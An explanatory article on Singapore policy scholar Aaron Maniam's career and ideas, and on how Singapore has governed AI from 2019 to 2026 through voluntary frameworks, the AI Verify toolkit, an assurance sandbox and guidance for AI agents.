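# Aaron Maniam on what small states like Singapore show about AI governance

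## From Singapore's futures unit to its digital ministry, 2004 to 2023

Aaron Maniam is a Singaporean policy scholar and former civil servant who works on how governments use digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and plan for the long term. He spent nearly two decades in Singapore's public service, left in 2023 to teach at the University of Oxford, and has since returned to Singapore. He chairs the South African government's international advisory group on digital transformation and belongs to a British panel on redesigning the digital centre of government, according to *Aaron Maniam*, a biography published by Para Limes, whose governing board he sits on.

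AI governance is the laws, guidance and institutions through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use AI. The largest powers can shape the technology through their companies or the size of their markets. A small state, with a small population and home market, usually cannot set world rules on its own. Singapore, with about six million people, is a small state, yet it has issued AI guidance steadily since 2019. Maniam's years in government offer some evidence, most of it indirect, on whether Singapore's size helped or hindered it and whether other countries could do the same.

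Maniam is now Professor in Practice at the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy and Deputy Director of its Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank, as he states in his own account on the university's *Aaron Shahril Yusoff Maniam*. He was Fellow of Practice at the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, from 2023 to 2026, and remains Associate Faculty there. The University of Oxford's *Dr Aaron Maniam* still lists him as a fellow, while the Japanese edition of the World Economic Forum's *Aaron Maniam* places him in Singapore. He probably moved after 24 February 2026, when a news item on the Blavatnik School's *Digital, Cyber and AI* page still gave his old title.

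### Planning for more than one future

Maniam joined the Singapore government in 2004, after degrees at Oxford and Yale. The Internet Governance Forum's *Aaron Maniam*, a biography of March 2022, traces the early posts: the North America desk of the foreign service, then the embassy in Washington, where he handled relations with Congress, and then the Public Service Division, which looks after the civil service as a whole. There he worked on scenarios and long-term trends, and in January 2010 he became the first head of the Centre for Strategic Futures, a new unit for studying the long-range changes that might affect Singapore. (The Centre for Future Generations' *Aaron Maniam*, from a Brussels think tank that he advises, dates his tenure from 2009 to 2012.)

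The unit practised strategic foresight, which means planning against several possible futures instead of one forecast. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to build a public service on one foreign company's AI model. A forecaster would estimate the chance that the company keeps selling access on today's terms, and if the chance looked high, the ministry would sign. In a scenario exercise, officials would describe in some detail a world where access continues, one where a foreign government cuts it off, and one where free models make the contract a waste of money. They would then ask what they would wish they had done in each world, and which early signs would show that it was arriving. They might still sign, but with an exit clause and a tested substitute. Anyone can score a forecast against what happened, but scenarios without probabilities are very hard to prove wrong, which makes it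 hard to say how much good a foresight unit does.

Maniam argued for the method in Public Service Division's *Everything We Do is Designing an Experience of Some Kind* (2021), saying that officials should prepare for many contingencies because a single future they had prepared for might turn out to be the wrong one. In GovInsider's *How can Singapore steer through volatility?*, an interview from the pandemic years, he argued that a written report about the future seldom moves the people who have to act on it, and that leaders should take part in the exercise themselves. One way to do this was to have them write the front page of a newspaper dated ten years ahead. In another exercise, the Institute of Policy Studies hired a theatre company to act out different futures, with altered lyrics to well-known national songs. It followed this with a "Museum of the Future" whose exhibits included school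 examination books, which were obsolete in a society that had come to care less about grades.

He also wanted a shared vocabulary, so that people who disagree about the future can at least argue about the same thing. GovInsider illustrates this with the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success, meaning about one in three, but Kennedy did not understand it that way.

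In July 2011 Maniam moved to the Civil Service College, which trains Singapore's officials, to direct its institute for leadership programmes. A year later he started a laboratory there for simulations and serious games that drew on military wargames and scenario planning. In one game, Cents and Sensibilities, players had to fund new facilities for a school and learned the rules of public finance and procurement as they encountered them.

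### The doctorate and "in-skilling"

Maniam spent three years at the Ministry of Trade and Industry, where he coordinated economic policy and regulated manufacturing, services and tourism. He then began a doctorate at the Blavatnik School of Government in October 2017 and finished it in June 2022. The school describes it as a comparison of leading digital states such as Estonia, New Zealand and Singapore, and Para Limes says it examined how tax and social policy agencies in the three countries went digital.

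Its main finding, as he has explained it in interviews, concerns who inside a government understands the technology it is buying. His remedy is "in-skilling", a word he coined and defines in Governance Matters' *In-skilling Our Way to a Digital Government* as building capability inside government, in contrast to outsourcing. States routinely do this when they train teachers and nurses. With software, he says, they are tempted to hand the whole job to a vendor because they cannot match the expertise of a Google or a Facebook.

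He gives the Estonian agency that handles social payments and New Zealand's project to digitalise its education payroll as examples of how that goes wrong. He says the trouble starts before anyone writes code, because officials without technical knowledge cannot specify what they need and leave the vendor to do it. Later, they cannot judge whether the vendor's work is any good. He says that before outsourcing, an agency should ask whether the project is critical to its mission, how specific it is to that agency, what success would look like and how to measure it.

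Maniam found that all three governments concentrated on the same three sets of skills. They wanted engineers and programmers, leaders who understood a technology well enough to see where it was heading even if they could not build it, and people who could manage a contract for something that keeps changing. A buyer cannot fully describe a digital overhaul on the day of purchase, as they could a desk or a laptop. The project changes as it proceeds, and someone on the government's side has to tell a reasonable change from an expensive one.

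Government does not have to do all of this itself. Maniam sees no point in officials building a website chatbot when they can buy one, and he thinks the internal team would need perhaps five or ten specialists. Where money is short, he would use outsourced projects to train government staff, placing them on the vendor's project so that they can do more of the next one. He applied a similar rule when he was building up foresight in Singapore's government. For every person he lent to another agency's project, that agency had to supply two, so that it would not depend on his team permanently.

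The three countries acquired these skills differently. Singapore used public scholarships, on-the-job training and its leadership programmes. New Zealand, which had earlier brought business methods into its public service, hired from the private sector and turned to legislative reform. Estonia redirected engineers, a strength it owed partly to Soviet space and scientific research. Maniam concluded that each method suited its country's administrative culture, and that there was no point in applying a Singapore strategy in a New Zealand department.

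It is plausible that a buyer needs to understand what it is buying, and the two failures fit that claim, but two cases are not enough to tell whether the cause was a lack of skill, bad luck, haste or a poor vendor. Maniam was also a senior official in one of the three governments for the second half of the doctorate, which gave him access and perhaps a stake. Estonia and New Zealand both have fewer people than Singapore, so the comparison includes no large country. It can show that three small countries took different routes to the same skills, but not what smallness contributed.

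### In charge of digital policy

Maniam became a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information in January 2020, two years before he finished the doctorate, and stayed until mid-2023. The ministry is now called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. He oversaw its work on the digital economy, digital literacy and inclusion, and digital diplomacy, which includes data agreements with other countries and digital chapters in trade treaties. OECD's *Aaron Maniam*, a biography from the same period, also lists digital regulation. These biographies do not name him as the author of any of Singapore's AI frameworks.

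The Public Service Division's *We're Learning How to Roll with the Punches and Be More Agile* (2021) describes his team's work in this portfolio. The team worked on programmes that subsidised small firms starting to go online, lent them experienced technologists as mentors, and gave computers and internet access to families in need. It also dealt with disinformation, competition, data security and privacy, while trying to leave businesses room to innovate. His job therefore involved both promoting and restraining technology, which correspond to two of the three roles he would later identify for governments, those of enabler and regulator. The third was user.

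Two themes recur in what he said while in office. One is agility, by which he meant acting on a small scale and correcting course before all the research is complete. He gave the example of the voice-chat app Clubhouse. When it became popular, the minister proposed within a couple of weeks that the ministry hold a public dialogue on it and see what it learned. An experiment like that does little harm if it fails, so it is a weak guide to cases where a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo.

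The other theme is that governments should work with firms and citizens, acting as a steward and convener. Maniam told GovInsider that decisions on taxation and national security should stay with government, but he saw a growing range of questions on which citizens had good ideas. Conversations with people who work on disability, for instance, helped bring sign-language interpretation to televised broadcasts of major speeches. He also thought that people, mindsets and culture mattered much more than the structure of government, because any institution eventually goes out of date. That would make Singapore's experience harder to export, since other countries can copy a government's structure more easily than its culture.

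The interviews from these years are about digital technology in general. They contain very little about AI and no argument for voluntary rules over binding ones.

### What size changes

A small state can have an advantage in governing AI because its public bodies are few and close to the firms they regulate. Singapore is a city-state without provinces, so no regional legislature can pass a rival law on data or AI, and the officials who write a rule work near many of the firms that must follow it. The Tech for Good Institute's *Pathfinding in Digital Governance* describes a compact arrangement: a group under the Prime Minister's Office set the direction for digital government and coordinated the ministries, Maniam's ministry oversaw digital economy policy, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public agency under that ministry, both regulates and develops the technology and media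 sectors. With so few bodies involved, decisions can be passed on quickly. The same closeness has a drawback, since an agency that must help an industry grow may hesitate to restrain it.

Short lines of command also suit three approaches to regulation. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited setting in which firms test a new product while regulators learn from the results. A voluntary framework is published government guidance that firms are not legally required to follow. Light-touch regulation relies on guidance, testing and existing law before adding new binding rules. All three depend on frequent contact between officials and firms, which is easier to keep up in one city than across a continent.

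The case against begins with market size. If a large economy bans a product, its maker loses a large share of its sales and may redesign the product for everyone, but if a country of six million does so, the maker can leave. Singapore also depends on foreign companies for the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* states that a small, open economy cannot change how developers build those models worldwide through its own statutes alone. Singapore can hold local companies responsible when they use these models, wherever the computers are, which gives it some control over domestic uses but rather little over the models' design.

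Other constraints are physical and diplomatic. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists land, energy and population among them, and describes steering safely between China and the United States as perhaps the most daunting challenge for Singapore's AI policy. Maniam has made similar remarks about his country's size. He told GovInsider that people naturally want order but that Singapore cannot always have it, because globalisation buffets the country, and he repeated to Governance Matters the local saying that people are Singapore's only natural resource.

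One response is to seek influence together with other countries. Tech for Good Institute's *Rules in Action* explains Singapore's interest in shared digital norms by its reliance on trade. It argues that compatible rules help a small exporter keep its markets open and retain some autonomy. In October 2022, Singapore's officials held a reception in Geneva to mark the launch of a digital branch of the Forum of Small States, an informal group of countries at the United Nations. The guests included the UN's technology envoy, whom Lew welcomed in his speech (*Transcript of Remarks by CE/IMDA Mr Lew Chuen Hong*, 2022). The launch took place while Maniam was in charge of digital diplomacy, but this does not show that the idea was his.

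Weak bargaining power might also explain why a small state would prefer guidance to law, since it cannot compel the largest firms and does not want to drive them away. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes that this preference is neutral. It argues that soft regulation is a strategic decision to let market actors build most of the infrastructure, and that Singapore itself prospered through heavy public investment and close coordination between state and capital. This objection matters to the argument about size because it implies that a small state can choose whether to adopt light-touch rules.

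It also points to the importance of state capacity, which the case for smallness tends to leave out. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, with the staff, skills, money and systems that this takes. Many countries are as small as Singapore, but few have its capacity. A short chain of command is of little use without people who can do the work. Smallness can even make capacity harder to build, because understanding an advanced AI system takes roughly the same expertise in a country of one million people as in one of three hundred million, and the smaller country has far fewer people to recruit from. Most governments could find Maniam's five or ten specialists for one project, but finding them for every ministry that buys or regulates AI is a much larger task.

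## Maniam's case for governments as regulators, enablers and users of AI, 2023 to 2026

Maniam set out the three roles in a 2023 essay, *AI: Three Emerging Thoughts from a Public Policy School*, soon after he moved to Oxford. He wrote that governments have to limit AI's harms, help its good uses grow, and remember that they use AI themselves and need the knowledge to use it well. He pointed to Canada, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom as countries whose national strategies already covered all three.

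Each role needs different skills. An enabling team hands out grants and incentives and helps develop talent. A regulating team has to spot harms and treat them "surgically", as he put it, without over- or under-responding. A team that uses AI has to try things out, learn from them and change course. Maniam thinks a government will seldom find all these skills in one person, so it should recruit for each role. The leaders above the three teams will then get conflicting advice, which they must reconcile.

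Maniam thinks governments are better at some of these roles than others. In an interview with Apolitical, an online platform for public servants, probably in 2024, he said that most governments know they must regulate, even if they do it badly, and that the more competitive economies also understand enabling. He considers governments still weak as users. He gave an example from his own life in the Canada School of Public Service's *Public Goods of Public Service* (2026), a recorded talk to Canadian officials. When he lost his wallet in Britain, blocking his Singapore bank cards took five minutes and getting a working British one took an hour. His British residence permit took six weeks, and he had to resubmit biometric data that the government already held. A permit needs more checking than a bank card, and Maniam grants that governments have to be accountable in ways that banks may not,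 but he still found the difference egregious.

### One chatbot, three roles

Suppose a welfare ministry wants a chatbot to answer 100,000 questions a month about benefits, and 2% of its answers in trials are wrong. The team that will use the chatbot values it because officials would not have to deal with the 98,000 questions it answers correctly. The regulating team worries that 2,000 people a month would get bad advice and that some of them would never claim money the state owes them. It wants a person to check every answer about eligibility, which would cancel much of the saving. The enabling team wants to give the contract to a young local company so that the country has a firm that can do such work, although a large foreign vendor's product makes fewer mistakes.

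Maniam says leaders must manage the trade-offs, but he gives no rule for ranking them. His advice of "neither over- nor under-responding" settles little, because supporters of strict law and supporters of voluntary guidance would both accept it and still disagree about how much is too much. It is not an argument for light-touch regulation.

In the 2023 essay, Maniam also criticises chatbots of this kind, using them as his example of AI that changes very little because a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. A bolder ministry would use the records it already holds so that nobody had to ask. For instance, it could start paying child benefit when it learned of a birth from the hospital. That would probably be a better service, but it would make the regulating team's work harder. The ministry would have to link personal records across agencies, and its mistakes would lead to wrong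 or missed payments without anyone having made an enquiry.

He is more specific about enabling. He told the Canadian officials about Singapore's "Yellow Pages" rule, named after the old telephone directory, under which the state should buy what a company already provides well instead of making its own. He also thinks the state should stop intervening once it begins to crowd out what firms and community groups could do.

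### Buying, and regulating, what keeps changing

A government that follows the Yellow Pages rule will buy a great deal, and Maniam told Apolitical that governments need to be "good buyers" as well as good at finding vendors. He listed the same skills as in his doctorate but said more about the contracts, which he thinks should not commit a government for long. He favours relational contracting, in which the two sides keep adjusting the work as the technology changes instead of holding each other to a specification set on the first day.

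He would also split projects into modules. He said very large projects are nearly always destined to fail because the technology overtakes them before they are finished. In the welfare ministry's case, one contract might cover the language model, another the database of benefit rules and a third the records of conversations. When a better model came out, the ministry would replace only that part.

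This advice reflects Maniam's broader view of change. He told Apolitical that there is no steady state, although officials learn to aim for one. Instead of a "new normal", he speaks of a "never normal" in which new problems and possibilities keep arriving and a five-year plan is of limited use.

He was speaking mostly about procurement and administration, but each idea has a counterpart in law. A legislature could write an adjustable rule by putting duties in a statute, such as testing a system before release and reporting serious faults, and leaving the test methods to guidance that a regulator can revise. Under a modular approach, it would regulate medical advice and credit scoring separately, so that amending one rule did not reopen the other. If no steady state is coming, every rule needs a review date. Maniam (2024), in *Beyond Control Towers, Vending Machines, Networks and Platforms*,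 recalls a senior leader in Singapore who thought all policies should carry a sell-by date.

In Canada, Maniam suggested that where a rule stands in the way of a new technology, officials could first try the technology in a few settings and then decide how to change the rule. He likes experiments that cost little if they fail. Singapore's transport authority once offered free metro rides to people who travelled before 7:30 in the morning. By his account, very few took up the offer because they preferred to sleep, and the authority learned this without spending much.

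This flexibility has drawbacks. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive safety tests wants to know that the rule will be the same in three years. A contract that both sides keep renegotiating favours the side that knows more, which with AI will often be the vendor. Separate rules can leave gaps between them. Small experiments are also easy to start and never finish. Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, starts from the fact that many AI tools never get beyond the pilot stage. Webb, a professor of international law at the Blavatnik School, thinks involving communities from the outset could be the key. Maniam puts more weight on procurement. He told the Canadians that a World Economic Forum group he sits on, which is supposed to discuss digital infrastructure, spends much of its time on procurement because nothing else can happen until the procurement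 rules are right.

### How far firms may police themselves

Maniam's clearest statement on self-regulation comes from *AI and the Future of Governance*, an interview for Center for the Edge, a think tank at the consulting firm Deloitte. Michelle Khoo, who co-leads the think tank, asked him how governments can balance responsibility and control. He answered that the state should maintain standards and provide the public infrastructure on which others build digital technology. Private companies could then do "some amount of self-policing and self-regulation", while citizens needed to know enough to make discerning decisions.

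One objection is that firms under commercial pressure police themselves poorly. A company that delays a product to test it for another month bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the harm from a faulty product falls on other people. If its rivals do not wait, its caution may only lose it customers. Outsiders usually cannot see the tests, so they cannot reward a careful firm. Citizens' literacy offers little protection here, because a claimant whom the chatbot wrongly turns away has no way of knowing that the answer was wrong.

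Maniam comes closest to a reply in the Canadian talk, where he said that governments must know enough to hold companies to account and not be "taken for a ride". But he was talking about vendors, from whom a ministry can withhold payment. It has no such leverage over a developer from whom it buys nothing. He did tell Khoo that businesses sometimes pursue innovation at the expense of their social role as employers, so he does not assume that their interests match the public's. He leaves open who would write the standards, who would inspect the firms and what would happen to one that failed, so his answer is compatible with either a voluntary code or a licensing law with company audits.

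He has been more explicit about law when discussing possible futures. In the Canadian talk, he described four futures, which differ in whether AI transforms society or reinforces what is already there, and in whether the effects are good or bad.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI transforms** | Abundance and powerful new uses; the response is skills policy | Disinformation, culture wars and online harms; the response is regulation and legislation |
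| **AI reinforces** | Convenience and efficiency; governments keep up through skills | Inequality; the response is subsidies and transfers |

So he does call for legislation, at least where AI transforms society for the worse. But the grid is too neat about AI that reinforces what already exists. A lending system that reproduces old discrimination clearly does this, and the people it turns down need a law against it more than a subsidy.

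### From machine to moral ecology

The lower row of the grid reflects a recurring worry in Maniam's recent work. He often cites Conway's Law, the programmer Melvin Conway's observation that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. In *Varieties of Engagement in Government Citizen Interactions* (2025), an essay in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, he applies it to the state, arguing that adopting new technology makes hierarchical organisations more hierarchical and decentralised ones more decentralised. This view is compatible with his claim in an earlier interview with The Futures Centre that technology itself is neutral, but it places much more responsibility on the organisation.

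If AI takes on the shape of the institution that adopts it, then how officials picture that institution matters, which may also explain why Maniam, a specialist in digital policy, has spent a decade writing about metaphors. Maniam (2015), in *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 1)*, warned that people who think of an organisation as a machine pay too little attention to its human side and to how its members adapt to one another. Challenge's *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 2)* recommended thinking of the governed world as an ecosystem rather than a fortress, and being willing to adjust earlier decisions as new information comes in.

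At that time he favoured another metaphor, government as a platform, which he took from the publisher Tim O'Reilly. In this metaphor, the state enables businesses and civic groups to do some of the governing themselves. Challenge's *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 3)* adds that a government acting as a platform still has a duty to regulate, a condition relevant to the argument about self-policing.

By 2024 he thought the platform metaphor was too static, assumed that government dominates everyone else, and treated the links between users as mere transactions. He proposed "moral ecology" instead. In ETHOS's *Metaphors & Mental Models* (2021) he had already compared learning to a garden, which needs pruning as well as planting. He now argued that governance is also alive and untidy, and that policies should die off when their time has passed. But unlike lions and gazelles, he argued, governments,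 companies and citizens have duties to one another.

The article is not about AI, but each of its pictures of government suggests a different approach to AI policy. Officials who think of government as a machine would write a detailed rule and expect compliance. Those who think of it as a platform would build the identity and data systems and let companies create services on top. Those who think of it as an ecosystem would expect side effects, watch for them, and involve the affected people from the start. Maniam also wants governments to hire historians, philosophers and ecologists alongside engineers and lawyers.

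The ecology metaphor is a sensible guide to conduct, but it cannot settle disputes. If everyone in the ecology is responsible for everyone else, it is hard to say who must pay when an AI system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. A court would need something closer to the machine metaphor, with a named official or company and a written duty.

His Canadian talk has a more practical list. He and his colleagues examined the AI strategies of the 20 highest-ranked governments in the United Nations index of digital government, and found that all of them made good use of six kinds of "infrastructure":

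- hardware such as cables, data centres and computing power
- laws and regulations
- people with the right skills
- a culture of experiment
- institutions that prepare for the future
- ways of involving citizens

The sample includes only governments that already do well. Low-ranked governments may have written much the same things into their strategies, so without examining them nobody can tell whether the six items on the list help. The host had introduced Singapore as an answer to Canadians who say their country is too small to do what Americans do, but hardly anything on the list depends on population. Hardware comes closest, because data centres need land and power.

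### Willing and unwilling participants

Maniam has examined citizen involvement more closely than any other part of the programme. In his 2025 essay, he asks why some public engagement exercises succeed while others never begin, and looks for the answer in the motives of the individuals involved. He distinguishes four types of engagement, according to whether officials and citizens are each willing to engage. When both are willing, they learn from each other and the results are rich. When only citizens are willing, they form a grassroots movement without official backing. When only officials are willing, the result is a stiff town hall meeting with prepared questions, which the public may regard as theatre. When neither side is willing, the exercise ends early or never takes place.

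He uses game theory to explain why the last type may be common. Suppose officials and citizens each gain 3 if both make an effort and 1 if neither does. If only one side makes the effort, it gets 0 and the other still gets 1. A side that expects the other to take part with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from joining in and a certain 1 from holding back, so it should join only if *p* is above one third. A bad experience may lower its estimate of *p*. One politician told Maniam of being "once bitten, twice shy" after participants' demands had spiralled. If both sides' estimates fall below one third, both hold back, and neither can do better by changing course alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

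With these numbers, joint effort is also an equilibrium, so regular contact that raises each side's trust above one third would be enough. If one side could gain more by letting the other do the work, trust would not be enough and they would need binding commitments. Maniam recommends both regular contact and binding commitments.

In the essay, Maniam presents AI as a tool for people who are already willing to engage. It can translate in real time, gather expert input and points of agreement from large amounts of material, mediate between participants who disagree, and put opening questions to far more groups than human facilitators could reach. He does not expect it to change anyone's motives or to equalise power between a minister and a member of the public. The welfare ministry's consultation about the chatbot will therefore do little good if officials have already signed the contract,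 however good the translation is.

### People with AI, and AI alone

Maniam also took these subjects to a wider public in a four-part documentary, *Raising Expectations* (2026). The Blavatnik School of Government says it examines what it means for AI to think and how AI affects inequality, health and who controls information. He filmed it in Singapore, India, China, Brussels and Britain, and talked to farmers, schoolteachers and rural health workers as well as engineers. He said the makers wanted "deeper, more nuanced questions" than those already being asked. The distributor, TVF International, adds the question of who is accountable when machines make decisions.

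In 2023, Maniam wrote that predictions of AI replacing people assume that only the machines will improve, when people learn too. He told Khoo that AI's effect on inequality depends heavily on whether it replaces workers or augments them. If it replaces them, the least skilled will lose their jobs first, so governments should support those whose work is hardest to augment while they retrain.

As evidence he cited the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One key conclusion he drew was that AI alone would beat people alone but was very unlikely to beat people and AI together. The match cannot show that, because no team of people and AI played in it.

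A mixed team does better only if the human knows when to overrule the machine. If a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and an official reverses ten of its answers at random, about nine right answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes right, so the score falls to about 82. The official helps only if more than half of the reversals are correct, which gets harder as the system improves.

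In the Apolitical interview, Maniam also said that judgement, evaluation and deciding what to prioritise should be left to people. He said generative AI is not good at these tasks, though it is good at gathering ideas from a wide range of material and at editing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested one kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scoring their answers against the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. However, the test favours humans because it uses human opinion as the standard.

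The result fits Maniam's claim, but one specialised task is too little to support the claim in general. The test scored the models on their own, so it provides no evidence on whether people with AI do better than AI alone.

Some decisions can't be tested this way. No model can be scored on whether scarce money should go first to elderly people or to young families, because there is no correct answer. That choice is left to a minister because voters can remove a minister, and this reason would hold even if the model were wiser. In more routine work, people may end up doing less without anyone deciding that they should. In NUS Computing's *How much is too much when it comes to AI?*, Hahn Jungpil, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that augmentation turns into replacement over time unless people deliberately stay involved in the work. An official who has approved the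 chatbot's answers for two years may no longer be able to spot the 2% that are wrong.

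## How Singapore has governed AI, 2019 to 2026

Singapore's government released its first AI guidance for companies in every industry in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The second edition, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC)'s *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is for companies that use AI at scale. It asks them to do four things: make someone responsible for AI risks, decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, manage their data and models, and tell customers how they use AI. The degree of human involvement should depend on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo it. A shop might let a model choose product recommendations by itself, while a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

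The framework is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Following it gives a company some evidence that it acted responsibly, but the company must still obey data protection law and the rules of its own industry.

The first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework predates Maniam's time at the Ministry of Communications and Information. The second came out on 21 January 2020, the month he became a Deputy Secretary there, so it was probably mostly finished before he arrived. The AI Verify testing toolkit of 2022 is the one major instrument clearly from his years overseeing digital economy policy, though his biographies do not credit him with it. The AI Verify Foundation, which supports the toolkit, dates from 2023, the year he left. The frameworks for generative AI and AI agents came later.

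### From principles to tests

AI Verify turns general principles into things a company can check. It covers 11 principles, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and its software tests fairness, explainability (whether people can find out why a system gave an answer) and robustness (whether it still works when its inputs change). For example, if a bank's lending model rejected 5% of the men and 12% of the women who would have repaid a loan, a fairness test could reveal the gap. The bank would decide whether to run the test and whether to close the gap.

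The framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, followed in May 2024. Two years later Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked who would be responsible for harm that occurs even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. He also asked whether the government was considering strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that the framework addresses such risks through guidelines on accountability, transparency and public trust, that courts could apply existing contract and tort law, and that it would study whether gaps remained. A gap may well remain, because a person who sues for negligence usually has to show carelessness, and a company that had followed the framework could reply that it had taken care.

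In January 2026 the government added guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making a payment or changing a database. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things for a company to do. For an agent that pays invoices, they might look like this:

- limit it to approved suppliers and small sums
- have a named employee approve anything larger
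- test it before use and control which services it can reach
- tell the staff who work with it what it can do, and train them

This framework is also voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose agent pays the wrong people may therefore be liable for the loss, but would not face a separate penalty for not following the guidance.

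Members of Parliament have asked when this might change. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agents framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said it would keep watching how agents were used and adjust the framework, but named no trigger. Asked in July for the thresholds at which it would regulate, MDDI (2026) said it considers how a company deploys the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. Singapore does pass binding rules aimed at particular harms. MDDI pointed out that employers who use AI will have to comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act, that the police can act against AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act, and that Parliament had already legislated against manipulated content depicting election candidates.

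The frameworks would currently be difficult to enforce. When Cai asked in February how the ministry planned to audit models for compliance, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing.

### One application in the sandbox

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox is meant to help produce those standards. AI assurance means testing and checking an AI system to show others that it behaves as claimed. The sandbox pairs companies that build or use generative AI with outside specialists who test their systems. It opened in July 2025, after a pilot that matched 17 companies with 16 testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

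The British bank Standard Chartered entered a generative AI application in the pilot. Under the current rules, such an application is eligible if it uses a large language model or a multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound), is in live use or intended for it, and would teach the organisers something new. The tester can check for invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, weakness to prompts written to trick the application, effects on health and safety, missing human oversight and breaches of regulations. The work lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report.

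In *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, Andrews reports that Mohammed Rahim, a chief data officer at the bank, said the exercise let the bank compare its approach with that of outsiders and evaluate the language model systematically. In autumn 2025 the bank was still piloting the application and incorporating what it had learned. Rahim gave no error rates, so his account is evidence that the bank found the exercise useful, but not that the application became safer.

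The sandbox gives no regulatory approval, and Singapore has no general AI law under which a regulator could grant it. The tests also have technical limits. Testers examine the application but not the underlying model, which the model's developer may later change. A short test cannot rule out rare failures either. If a tester put 300 typical questions to the welfare ministry's chatbot and found no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 questions a month, that would be about 1,000 harmful answers a month.

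There is little evidence of wider use. AI Verify Foundation (2026) names five more cases, including a supermarket group's public chatbot, a recruitment tool and a system tested in English, Thai and a mixture of the two. PDPC published a collection of examples in 2020. These show that some companies, probably the more careful ones, follow the guidance, but it is hard to know how many because companies do not have to report it.

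AI is spreading much faster than the sandbox is testing it. The Government of Singapore's *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of the national AI strategy, sets out a plan to help 10,000 smaller enterprises adopt AI over three years. If the sandbox kept up the pilot's pace of 17 companies in about three months, it would test about 200 companies over the same period, or 2% of that number. The sandbox publishes its methods so that others can use them. The government is also a heavy user of AI, and its assistant, Pair, has reached more than 80% of public officers.

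### Looking for influence abroad

Singapore built its tests to fit standards written elsewhere. AI Verify's principles map onto the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A mapping lists which parts of two documents address the same topics, so a company that has recorded a robustness test for one can reuse the record for the other. Derek Ho of the payments company Mastercard told Andrews that this lets a business apply the same controls in several countries. The mappings make Singapore's tests easier to use abroad, but others decided much of what the tests measure. Singapore is more likely to contribute methods of testing.

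Singapore also works through groups of countries. With Rwanda, it launched an AI playbook for the Digital Forum of Small States, which began in 2022 as a branch of the small states' group at the United Nations. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the playbook in *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) as a compilation of members' AI strategies. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid say in *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (2026) that it extended Singapore's own principles to the risks of frontier models. A compilation would help small states learn from one another, while an extension of Singapore's principles would do more to spread Singapore's approach. Members would not have to follow the playbook in either case.

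Singapore leads the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and gives training and support to members such as Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. When it chairs ASEAN in 2027, Singapore wants the region to adopt international standards and common tools for testing AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Tools designed in the region's most advanced AI economy may suit its neighbours poorly, and Forbes and colleagues already see a gap in capabilities that raises concerns about inclusion.

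An RSIS commentary calls Singapore a convenor and norm-setter. "Convenor" seems right. As evidence of norm-setting, the commentary cites initiatives Singapore has launched, but it names no country that changed a rule as a result.

### The case for waiting, and the objections

Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave Andrews the main economic reason for moving slowly on binding law. Singapore is small and closely connected to other countries, so if it regulates too quickly, companies can take advantage of different rules elsewhere and Singapore may lose growth. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, has given a second reason, which is that a "very light touch" leaves room to adapt as the technology changes.

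Lee's argument that companies might leave is a reason to regulate developers and start-ups lightly, but a weak reason to do the same for hospitals and banks. A developer can train a model abroad and sell access to it in Singapore. A hospital cannot move its patients in Singapore to a country with looser rules, and a bank would be reluctant to give up its Singaporean customers.

That distinction supports the view of a law professor at Singapore Management University, who suggested in Issues in Science and Technology that regulation might need to harden sector by sector as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. Singapore has partly done this. Its financial regulator has drawn up guidelines on AI risk and its health ministry has updated its own, but MDDI says that such guidelines may not be for compliance at first. Their first use is to give regulators feedback for later policy.

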